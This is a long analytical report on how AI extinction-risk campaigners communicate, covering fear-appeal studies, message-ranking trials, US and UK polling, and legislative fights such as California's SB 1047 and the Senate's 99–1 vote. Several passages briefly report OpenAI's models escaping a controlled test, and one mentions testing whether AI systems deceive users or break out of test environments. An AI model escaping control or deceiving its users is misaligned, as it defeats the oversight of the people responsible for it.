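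Expert disagreement is also a bigger problem for AI campaigners than it was for most of these movements. Scientists who argued about fallout and bird flu experiments agreed that radiation can cause cancer and that viruses can cause pandemics. They mainly disagreed about how large the risk was and whether it was worth taking. AI experts still disagree about whether a superintelligence would try to take control, so a campaigner can't honestly present extinction from AI as a settled scientific finding, the way a doctor can present the link between smoking and lung cancer.

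The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has never caused an extinction, so there are no past cases to count. Epidemiologists learn by comparing people who were exposed to something with people who weren't. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, the usual studies would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Superintelligence would expose the whole world at once, and if the pessimists are right, nobody would survive to study the results.

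The lack of cases affects campaigners as well as scientists. In mid-2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* observed that movements often grow around a shocking event, as the anti-nuclear movement did after Chernobyl, and that AI had not had one. The escape of OpenAI's models from a controlled test, disclosed in July 2026, comes closer, but it had no victims who could testify as the Love Canal families did.

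The baby-tooth survey suggests a partial way round this. Its organisers couldn't count deaths from fallout, so they measured how much fallout had reached children. Researchers can likewise test whether an AI system deceives its users or can break out of a test environment, and see whether the results get worse from one model to the next. But scientists knew fairly well how strontium-90 gets from a bomb into a tooth and what radiation does to bone, while AI researchers know far less about how deception seen in a test might lead to humans losing control.

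## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

If AI campaigners mainly need people to support policies, they need to know which messages win that support. Health researchers have tested frightening messages for more than sixty years, mostly about dangers that listeners can do something about, such as cancer, HIV and tetanus. Far fewer experiments have tested messages about AI, and their results seem to contradict one another. When researchers ask people which AI risk would move them to act, extinction comes last, yet people who read or hear about extinction do become more worried about it.

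### When frightening messages work

The best-known account of fear messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. Those who think it minor or remote lose interest. Those who take it seriously then judge efficacy, meaning whether an effective response exists and whether they could carry it out. If they see a good response, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If not, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

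Efficacy has two parts. Response efficacy is confidence that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is confidence that you can do it. Someone asked to write to a legislator about superintelligence has self-efficacy, since almost anyone can write a letter, but may well doubt that the letter will make a difference.

Early evidence supported the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear messages changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing remedy, and produced the most defensive reactions when they didn't. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review since then, is more favourable to fear. It combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total, and found that a fear message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction on average. This is a modest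 effect, meaning that a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the people who hadn't.

Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but leaving it out didn't make people less willing to follow the advice, contrary to a strict reading of the model. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear messages backfired. So a warning about AI that offers no remedy will probably be less effective than one that does, but the health evidence gives little reason to expect it to backfire.

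The same review weakens the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues took from terror management theory, that people shut out reminders of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues could test the theory because the message mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples. The theory predicts that mentioning death should make a message less effective when it asks people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, more effective when its advice would boost their self-esteem, and more effective after a delay. The data supported none of these predictions. The messages weren't about the death of everyone on Earth, but the general claim that people can't take in a message about dying looks doubtful.

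Another result from the review may be more useful for AI. A message can stress severity (how terrible the harm is) or susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to you). Messages that stressed only susceptibility changed what people intended and did. The theory predicts that messages stressing only severity will change attitudes but not behavior, and the evidence partly supported this. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be, but listeners who think of it as science fiction, or as a problem for the next century, won't feel susceptible. They would probably agree that it sounds dreadful but do nothing.

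A later review, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two kinds of efficacy, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear messages worked better when they gave reasons to think the recommended action was effective, but telling people that they could manage it made no difference. If that holds for politics, campaigners would do better to explain why representatives take notice of emails than to stress that sending one takes only two minutes.

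These reviews share a weakness in that few of their studies observed what people did. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, and found six. In those six, strong fear messages did more when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations in Bigsby and Albarracín's summary. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found effects on attitudes and smaller ones on intentions. Only one of the 54 checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening message and found the same uptake.

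Health studies also concern things people do for themselves, while AI campaigners ask for political action. The closest test of efficacy in politics comes from climate change. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an experiment with about 6,000 people. Some were told about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022. This barely changed their belief that the government responds to citizens, and it didn't make them more active. Others also watched a short fictional story about climate campaigners, presented as a loose backstory to the law. Their belief in government responsiveness rose by half a standard deviation, they looked up 54% more information about climate marches, and they gave 19% more to lobbying organisations. AI campaigners could tell a similar story, but it would be honest only if public pressure has changed some decisions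 about AI.

### Extinction at the bottom of the list

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran the most direct test of which AI harms get people to act. In a randomised trial in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms, and the group measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to start with nearer harms, reports that environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

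The top harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures each harm against the most motivating one. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The index ranks the harms but doesn't show how many more people would act after reading about one instead of another.

The trial also gave participants the chance to sign an actual petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter had done so by the end. That is a high figure, but it covers everybody in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups. If the trial kept to that, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than six percentage points in signing rates between groups could easily be due to chance.

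The founder finds the same pattern outside the trial. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a small-town petition in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. The townspeople were also opposing a particular building that a local authority could refuse, so they had good reason to think signing would work. Their success may reflect response efficacy as much as the appeal of environmental harms.

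Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar ranking among Americans using a different method. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

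The order varied slightly between groups. People aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth out of six, while most other groups put it last or second to last. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message about a chatbot therapist making its user doubt what was real. A theme's score can therefore depend heavily on a single sentence.

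Ranking messages shows which ones people prefer, but not whether any of them works. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages made people more likely to contact a politician or none did. The test had no control group, and it gave participants no chance to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also noticed that people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw them as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. So the winning theme may produce fewer letters to Congress than its score suggests.

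People are also unreliable judges of what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a 2026 study in which people said they would respond best to gentle, polite climate messages. When the researchers tried the messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones did better, and so did ones that told people what to do instead of asking them. Nobody has run a comparable field test for AI, and one might give different results. The climate result is still a reason to trust the British trial more than the American one, because the British trial at least showed people a real petition.

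An earlier test, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, found that the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was also the only invented one, as the rest came from news reports. Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, found that vivid storytelling did worse than a plain statement of the risk, at least in messages about jobs and children. The results may differ because they tested one sentence of a story in a list of messages, which is a poor substitute for a whole story.

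Both rankings also predate OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a controlled test. News seems to have affected the British results, as anger about child safety surged in people's written answers in the week when the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was at its peak. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives a first indication of how Americans responded after the escape. In July and August, Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to rate messages as they heard them. A case for safety rules worked with all four groups if it began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the escape, and ended with future catastrophe.

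Hearing about the escaped model may help people connect the nearer harms to extinction. But these were focus groups, and Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear the same points in a different order, so a speech that began with the escape might have worked just as well.

### Extinction messages do change beliefs

The most reliable experiments on extinction messages come from the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (*PNAS*, 2025). They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. About 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, people remained much more concerned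 about present harms than about extinction.

The technology founder cites this result as good news, and it does remove one objection to speaking about extinction. It also shows that even a headline read in a few seconds has some effect on the public. The result is consistent with the rankings, because Hoes and Gilardi asked how worried people were, and people can become more worried without becoming more willing to sign something.

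Campaigners have run smaller tests of longer material. *Paper summary* describes a 2023 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, of whether news articles and videos made Americans and Dutch people more aware that AI might cause extinction. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article based on an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and has to choose an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These effects are large for a three-minute article and probably exaggerated. People who have just read an argument can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and without a comparison group that read something else, it is hard to tell how much of the reported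 change came from wanting to please the researcher.

The same problem affects the best-documented test of a public talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

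The jump looks large mostly because of the form of the question. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move a whole range at a time. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 chose a higher range the second time and six chose a lower one.

The change was concentrated among people who were new to the subject:

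| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The expert row reflects only two people changing their minds, so it is very weak evidence. The general pattern is more believable, because someone who has read a lot about AI risk is unlikely to hear much new in an hour. Confidence also rose most among newcomers.

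People who attend an evening talk with "everyone dies" in the title are not typical of the public. Before the talk, this audience's median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93% of the audience already agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to complete the second. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations. They were also studying their own event. The results are decent evidence that an hour of argument and questions can shift the views of interested newcomers, but the surveys included no question about whether people planned to act.

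Polls are a poor way to fill these gaps, because people are often wrong about why they do things. In September 2026, after a series of public warnings by AI researchers, Opinium found that almost one in four British adults said the warnings had made them stop using AI or use it less. Some may have been losing interest in chatbots anyway. The poll, published in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, also found that 37% wanted a pause in the most powerful systems and 18% wanted development stopped altogether. If the answers about AI use are accurate, they fit the fear model fairly well, since frightened people did something within their power, even if it helps little.

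Long-term trends are no clearer. The founder's essay cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and takes this as a sign that extinction warnings are failing. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, thought such worry was holding steady. The polls presumably asked different questions. We also can't tell from a trend how much of the change was due to warnings, because other things happened in those years, including hundreds of millions of people getting used to chatbots.

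### Making the danger feel close

If messages about extinction do badly because extinction feels remote, messages that make it feel personal should do better. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026) tested this idea on other risks in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives as if some policy failure had happened. The system asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene based on the answers, and suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses.

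One experiment on science funding involved 1,007 Americans. Some spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by government cuts to the grants that train specialists. Others read a professionally written story about a girl whom medical research had cured of cancer. The rest used the same system as the first group to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, replaced the medical delay with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

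Compared with the professional story, the personal story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But its effects on policy attitudes were quite different. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the professional story and 0.67 compared with the unrelated writing. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10 respectively, and the 0.10 increase could be due to chance.

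Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger change on satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also switched to more sensitive questions in the second experiment, with sliders from 0 to 100, so the measurement may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that most Americans already support science, which leaves less room to change their attitudes. Attitudes shifted by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the professional story among people who knew little about science funding, but hardly changed among the rest.

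It is hard to say which of the two subjects extinction from AI resembles. Many people have never thought about it, as with satellites, and the Harvard newcomers changed their views more than anybody else. But large majorities already want more regulation of AI, so a general question about regulation leaves less room for support to rise than a question about a worldwide halt would. It may also be harder to write yourself into a story about human extinction than one about a delayed appointment, because it is difficult to imagine an ordinary day during an extinction.

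The Michigan studies count against the assumption that making a risk feel personal is enough to get people to support action on it. Participants were asked only whether they would oppose cuts to science funding or satellites, not to take any further action.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and the Harvard survey measured people's probability estimates, their confidence in those estimates, and whether they thought extinction should be a priority. Extinction messages raised all of these. Wilson also asked about support for regulation, which rose. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make people act, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act. Extinction messages did worst in both studies.

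Belief, policy support, intention and action are related, but a message can change one without changing the others. After the Harvard talk, a person might put the risk at 70%, favour a treaty if asked, and intend to write to a senator, but never do it. Others might not form the intention at all, because they believe the danger is real but think a treaty would be unenforceable, or because they want the treaty but see no point in saying so. The fear model predicts something like this when a message describes a large threat but offers no convincing response.

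People can also act without forming any belief about superintelligence, for example by signing a petition because a data centre will raise their electricity bill.

A ranking compares messages about extinction with messages on other subjects, while an experiment with a control group compares them with saying nothing. Extinction could be the weakest of six themes and still be worth talking about. That possibility matters less to an organisation with one advertising budget, which should spend it on whichever message does most for its aim, than to an individual who is talking to a friend anyway and would often otherwise say nothing about AI risk.

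Neither ranking shows why extinction came last. The subject itself might be the reason, in which case campaigners should talk about something else, at least in public. Or people might have been able to think of a plausible remedy for a polluting data centre but not for a superintelligence. In that case, campaigners should keep talking about extinction and spend more of the message on what governments could do and why they might do it.

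The messenger may matter less than people assume. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur on AI's energy use, negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. But energy use is fairly easy to understand, and the messenger could matter much more when a stranger claims that AI might kill everyone.

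### The missing trial

None of the AI studies followed people long enough to see whether the change lasted. The Harvard audience answered the second survey before going home. A belief that fades in a week is of little use to an AI campaign that needs voters to remember it at the next election. In health research, Earl and Albarracín (2007), in *Nature, Decay, and Spiraling of the Effects of Fear-Inducing Arguments*, could compare the immediate and delayed effects of HIV prevention programmes on condom use because enough of the original studies had followed up with their participants.

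The experiments also didn't measure votes. Polling for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that British people who favour regulating AI are more likely to vote than those who don't. A campaign for regulation might therefore gain more by making AI a higher priority for people who already agree with it than by persuading the others. An experiment could test that by asking people, some weeks after they see a message, to rank AI against the economy and health care as a reason to choose a candidate. Ballots are secret, so to get closer to actual votes, researchers would have to send a message to randomly chosen districts and compare their election results with those of similar districts that didn't get it.

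A more practical trial would test the subject of a message separately from its remedy. Researchers could write two versions of each message about extinction, jobs and children. One version would only describe the harm, and the other would add a specific policy and evidence that public pressure has changed such policies before. A seventh group would read about something unrelated. The researchers would then ask participants about their beliefs and policy support, and give them a real chance to act. Anspach and Draguljic (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, also gave people real chances to donate, volunteer or sign a petition, as well as asking whether they would, in two experiments on fictional campaigns about plastic pollution and education.

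Everyone in the AI trial would need to get the same request, and it should relate to extinction, such as a petition for a treaty on superintelligence. Messages about children might produce the most signatures for a child-safety law but the fewest for a treaty, and campaigners would want to know that before choosing a message.

Such a trial would have to be large. To reliably detect a rise in petition signing from 20% to 25%, it would need about 1,100 people in each group, or some 7,600 in all. Fewer people write to a legislator than sign a petition. If a message raised the share who write from 2% to 3%, each group would need about 3,800 people. Paying that many survey participants is expensive, which helps explain why most researchers settle for asking people what they think. A campaign group with a large mailing list could run the trial more cheaply by randomly assigning subscribers to different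 versions of its next appeal, though its subscribers would already be more worried about AI than the public.

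## Whether public pressure has changed decisions about AI

Persuading people that AI is dangerous reduces the danger only if their opinions affect what governments and companies do. Campaigners tend to assume public opinion has this effect, while many sceptics think lobbyists decide. Political scientists have studied this question across hundreds of older issues, and AI policy now has a short history to examine too.

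### Do ordinary people's wishes count?

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from a study of the United States, Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

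On its own, the support of average citizens predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page added affluent people and interest groups to the same model, the coefficient for average citizens dropped to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the other influences held constant, a proposed policy change had about a 30% chance of happening whether hardly any average citizens wanted it or nearly all did. The chance was 18% when one in five affluent people supported a change and 45% when four in five did. Interest groups made a similar difference.

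Average citizens still got what they wanted fairly often, because affluent people usually wanted the same thing. The correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78. Critics of the study focus on this overlap because it makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the rich won only 53% of those. Their count leaves out cases where both groups leaned the same way but one was much keener, which the original model does use. But that model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and Gilens and Page acknowledge that the rest may include large differences between kinds of issue.

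Campaigners hope that an issue's salience to voters is one of those differences. The argument is that lobbyists do best on technical matters that few voters notice, and that money matters less to a politician who expects to lose votes over an issue. Gilens and Page mention an old version of this idea, from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, but did not test it. Their cases were not especially obscure, because a pollster had thought each one worth asking about, but most subjects of polls never decide anyone's vote.

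Two field experiments give more direct evidence that legislators respond to the public. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico on how to spend a budget surplus, and sent half the members of the state's House the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with their constituents than the other half did. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan arranged for supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill to email randomly chosen legislators, and estimated that this raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. Both experiments involved state politicians and modest questions, so a US senator facing an industry with $100 million to spend on elections may react differently.

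Gilens and Page also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they are. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time, but a public that opposed a change usually got its way. This matters for AI because the law already lets companies build whatever they like. People who want to stop them need a new law, whereas people who want to keep an existing state law, or keep a data centre out of town, only have to block a change. So public pressure should work better for blocking changes than for passing new laws.

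### What Americans think in late 2026

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 American adults in September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

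Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

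CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in its September poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. An agreement with China might let the United States slow down and still stay ahead, but a politician who opposes any limits can also cite the public's support for developing AI faster than China.

A single poll can mislead because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, excluding polls of volunteer panels. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. One of them, by the Pew Research Center, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio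 of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now.

Polls showed public support for slowing AI development well before this year's scares. In August 2023, 72% of voters wanted it to slow down, according to a poll reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The poll was for the AI Policy Institute, which itself favours caution. A year later, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that the same institute had found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February, five months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. Congress passed no general AI safety law in those three years.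 Gilens and Page would have predicted that, but it could also be explained by voters not caring very much about the issue.

### Why concern doesn't always count

You can tell a pollster that AI worries you without giving up anything else you care about. At an election, you have to weigh it against rent and health care, and choose between candidates who differ on all of them. In a spring 2023 survey, an estimated 70% of American adults thought AI should be regulated, but 72% said they worried about it little or not at all in everyday life.

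Voters who care about AI may not know whom to reward. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but they split almost evenly on whether the tech industry, state governments or Congress would oversee AI best, so a member of Congress could conclude that doing nothing was politically safe.

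Other people feel they have no influence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. A poll counts him as concerned, but politicians won't hear from him unless he comes to think that a letter or a vote could help.

### Did worry about losing control halve?

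The technology founder's claim that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% needs checking. His source appears to be Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, published in July 2025, so the figure can't reflect anything that has happened since. A single survey also can't measure a fall, so the 67% must come from an earlier poll.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, but concern has kept rising among younger adults. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before becoming less favorable in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten respondents in Gallup's latest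 survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

People may well have become somewhat more relaxed about AI between 2023 and 2025. But neither Pew nor Gallup asked about loss of control, and the polls closest to that subject show no sharp fall in concern. In August 2023, 76% of Americans worried about extinction from machine intelligence, and this September 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. The wording and sampling differed, so the small drop means little. The founder's figure is at best out of date, and it is poor evidence that warnings about extinction have failed.

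### A veto in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities in favour, and the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies backed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out the largest models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

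Public opinion may have made it easier for legislators to vote for the bill, but it evidently didn't worry Newsom enough to stop him from vetoing it. Most Californians had probably never heard of the bill, and those who told a pollster they liked it were unlikely to vote against him because of the veto.

After the bill was defeated, some people who had wanted it, including Soares, decided that its backers had been too timid in public. Others decided that the backers had asked for too much and should look for rules that at least some companies could accept.

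Later events partly support the second group. After the veto, Newsom appointed a panel of experts, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. It required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers, but it dropped the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and outside audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

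A weaker bill is easier to pass, but it is unclear whether the fight over the first one was a waste. Newsom might never have appointed the panel if he had not just vetoed a bill that had passed both houses. Soares's lesson is also untested, because supporters never ran the blunt campaign he would have preferred.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, to which Republicans in Congress had added a ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI and several of the largest technology companies wanted national rules in place of state ones. Under the Senate version, states that enforced their own AI laws would have lost access to some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

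The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the ban. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, on a five-year version. Child-safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon attacked the compromise, and Blackburn withdrew from it. After that the ban had too few votes to survive, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

Organised pressure mattered, but much of it came from people with power or income at stake. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and they had reason to protect their authority whatever the public thought. Blackburn represents Nashville's music industry. Ordinary voters helped mainly by making it safe for politicians to side with these groups, because nobody could claim that the public wanted less regulation of AI. People worried about extinction were a small part of the coalition.

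The result fits the status quo bias Gilens and Page found, since the coalition only had to prevent a change. It has had to keep defending the status quo since then, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress returned to the subject in 2026.

### Briefing legislators in Britain

A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred MPs and members of the House of Lords, from several parties, to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The team did this largely by asking for meetings and explaining extinction risk directly.

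Most of these politicians changed their position, or took one for the first time, because a specialist explained the danger to them, not because voters were angry. That supports Alfour's complaint that AI safety groups were wrong to treat persuasion as the hard part. It is much weaker evidence for telling everyone about the danger. However, ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives, and a constituent's letter may make a politician more willing to meet with a specialist.

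Backbenchers risk very little by signing a statement, but ministers decide what becomes law. By one count, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain. The government did not back the superintelligence ban that ControlAI drafted. If ministers continue to ignore a hundred sympathetic colleagues, ControlAI may need to turn to voters.

### The November elections

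On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and most went against the industry, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Public opinion clearly influenced these decisions, because voters made them directly.

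However, the voters were voting about electricity bills, water and air pollution. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported in March that 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. A company that loses a vote in one town can try the next, where the same complaints apply, but moving the data centre does not change the extinction risk.

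Enough local defeats of data centre projects could still slow AI down by making computing power scarcer. By one estimate, local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Birnbaum. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a data centre's cost is spread over several years and a delayed project may still go ahead. But opposition on that scale is significant for the industry, and it arose without any agreement on superintelligence.

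The elections to Congress are harder to interpret. AI investors such as Marc Andreessen, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given tens of millions of dollars to help candidates who favoured light regulation. Anthropic had given $20 million to a group on the other side. The Democrats won, and Africanews' *US* expects Anthropic to face tougher scrutiny from the new Congress. AI probably wasn't the main reason they won, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and neither party had a clear lead on the issue. To find out whether any candidate lost because of AI, researchers would have to compare similar districts in which candidates took different positions on it.

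### Protests

The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. An organiser's estimate in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the total for the whole day at 500, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew a few dozen.

Part of the growth came from working with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Its founders included a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. The marchers included illustrators who felt that AI companies had stolen their work, and people worried about data centres' water use. Several people the reporter spoke to had not been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had reached well beyond people who read AI news. There is no sign that the march changed any company's plans. In November, protesters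 gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices after the company first sold shares to the public. Some carried signs calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

Small protests can grow into larger movements. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he took hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, which combined popular support with lobbying in Parliament. That campaign formed its national committee in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807. Ending slavery itself took about three more decades. Twenty years was quick for banning such a profitable trade, but most AI campaigners think they have less time than that.

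### What specialists won from inside

Specialists inside governments have secured measures that no protest has. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute the next month. It hired researchers from leading AI companies and inspired similar institutes in other countries.

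Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, and few voters noticed. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies helped shape the EU's AI Act. The EU has since weakened and delayed parts of it but kept the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect those models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported that month. The British institute survived the change of government in 2024, and its advice helped persuade Andy Burnham that humans might lose control of AI.

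Wins inside companies have been fragile too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the researchers had never received their full share. They had no law to appeal to, and hardly anyone outside the company could insist that OpenAI keep its promise.

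The survival of state AI laws may have more to do with their legal form than with public support. These laws had organised defenders and survived two attempts in Congress to override them, but overriding them takes a majority in both houses, while a president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The AI Security Institute has also lasted without a mass movement behind it, which counts against the idea that measures won by insiders last only if the public defends them.

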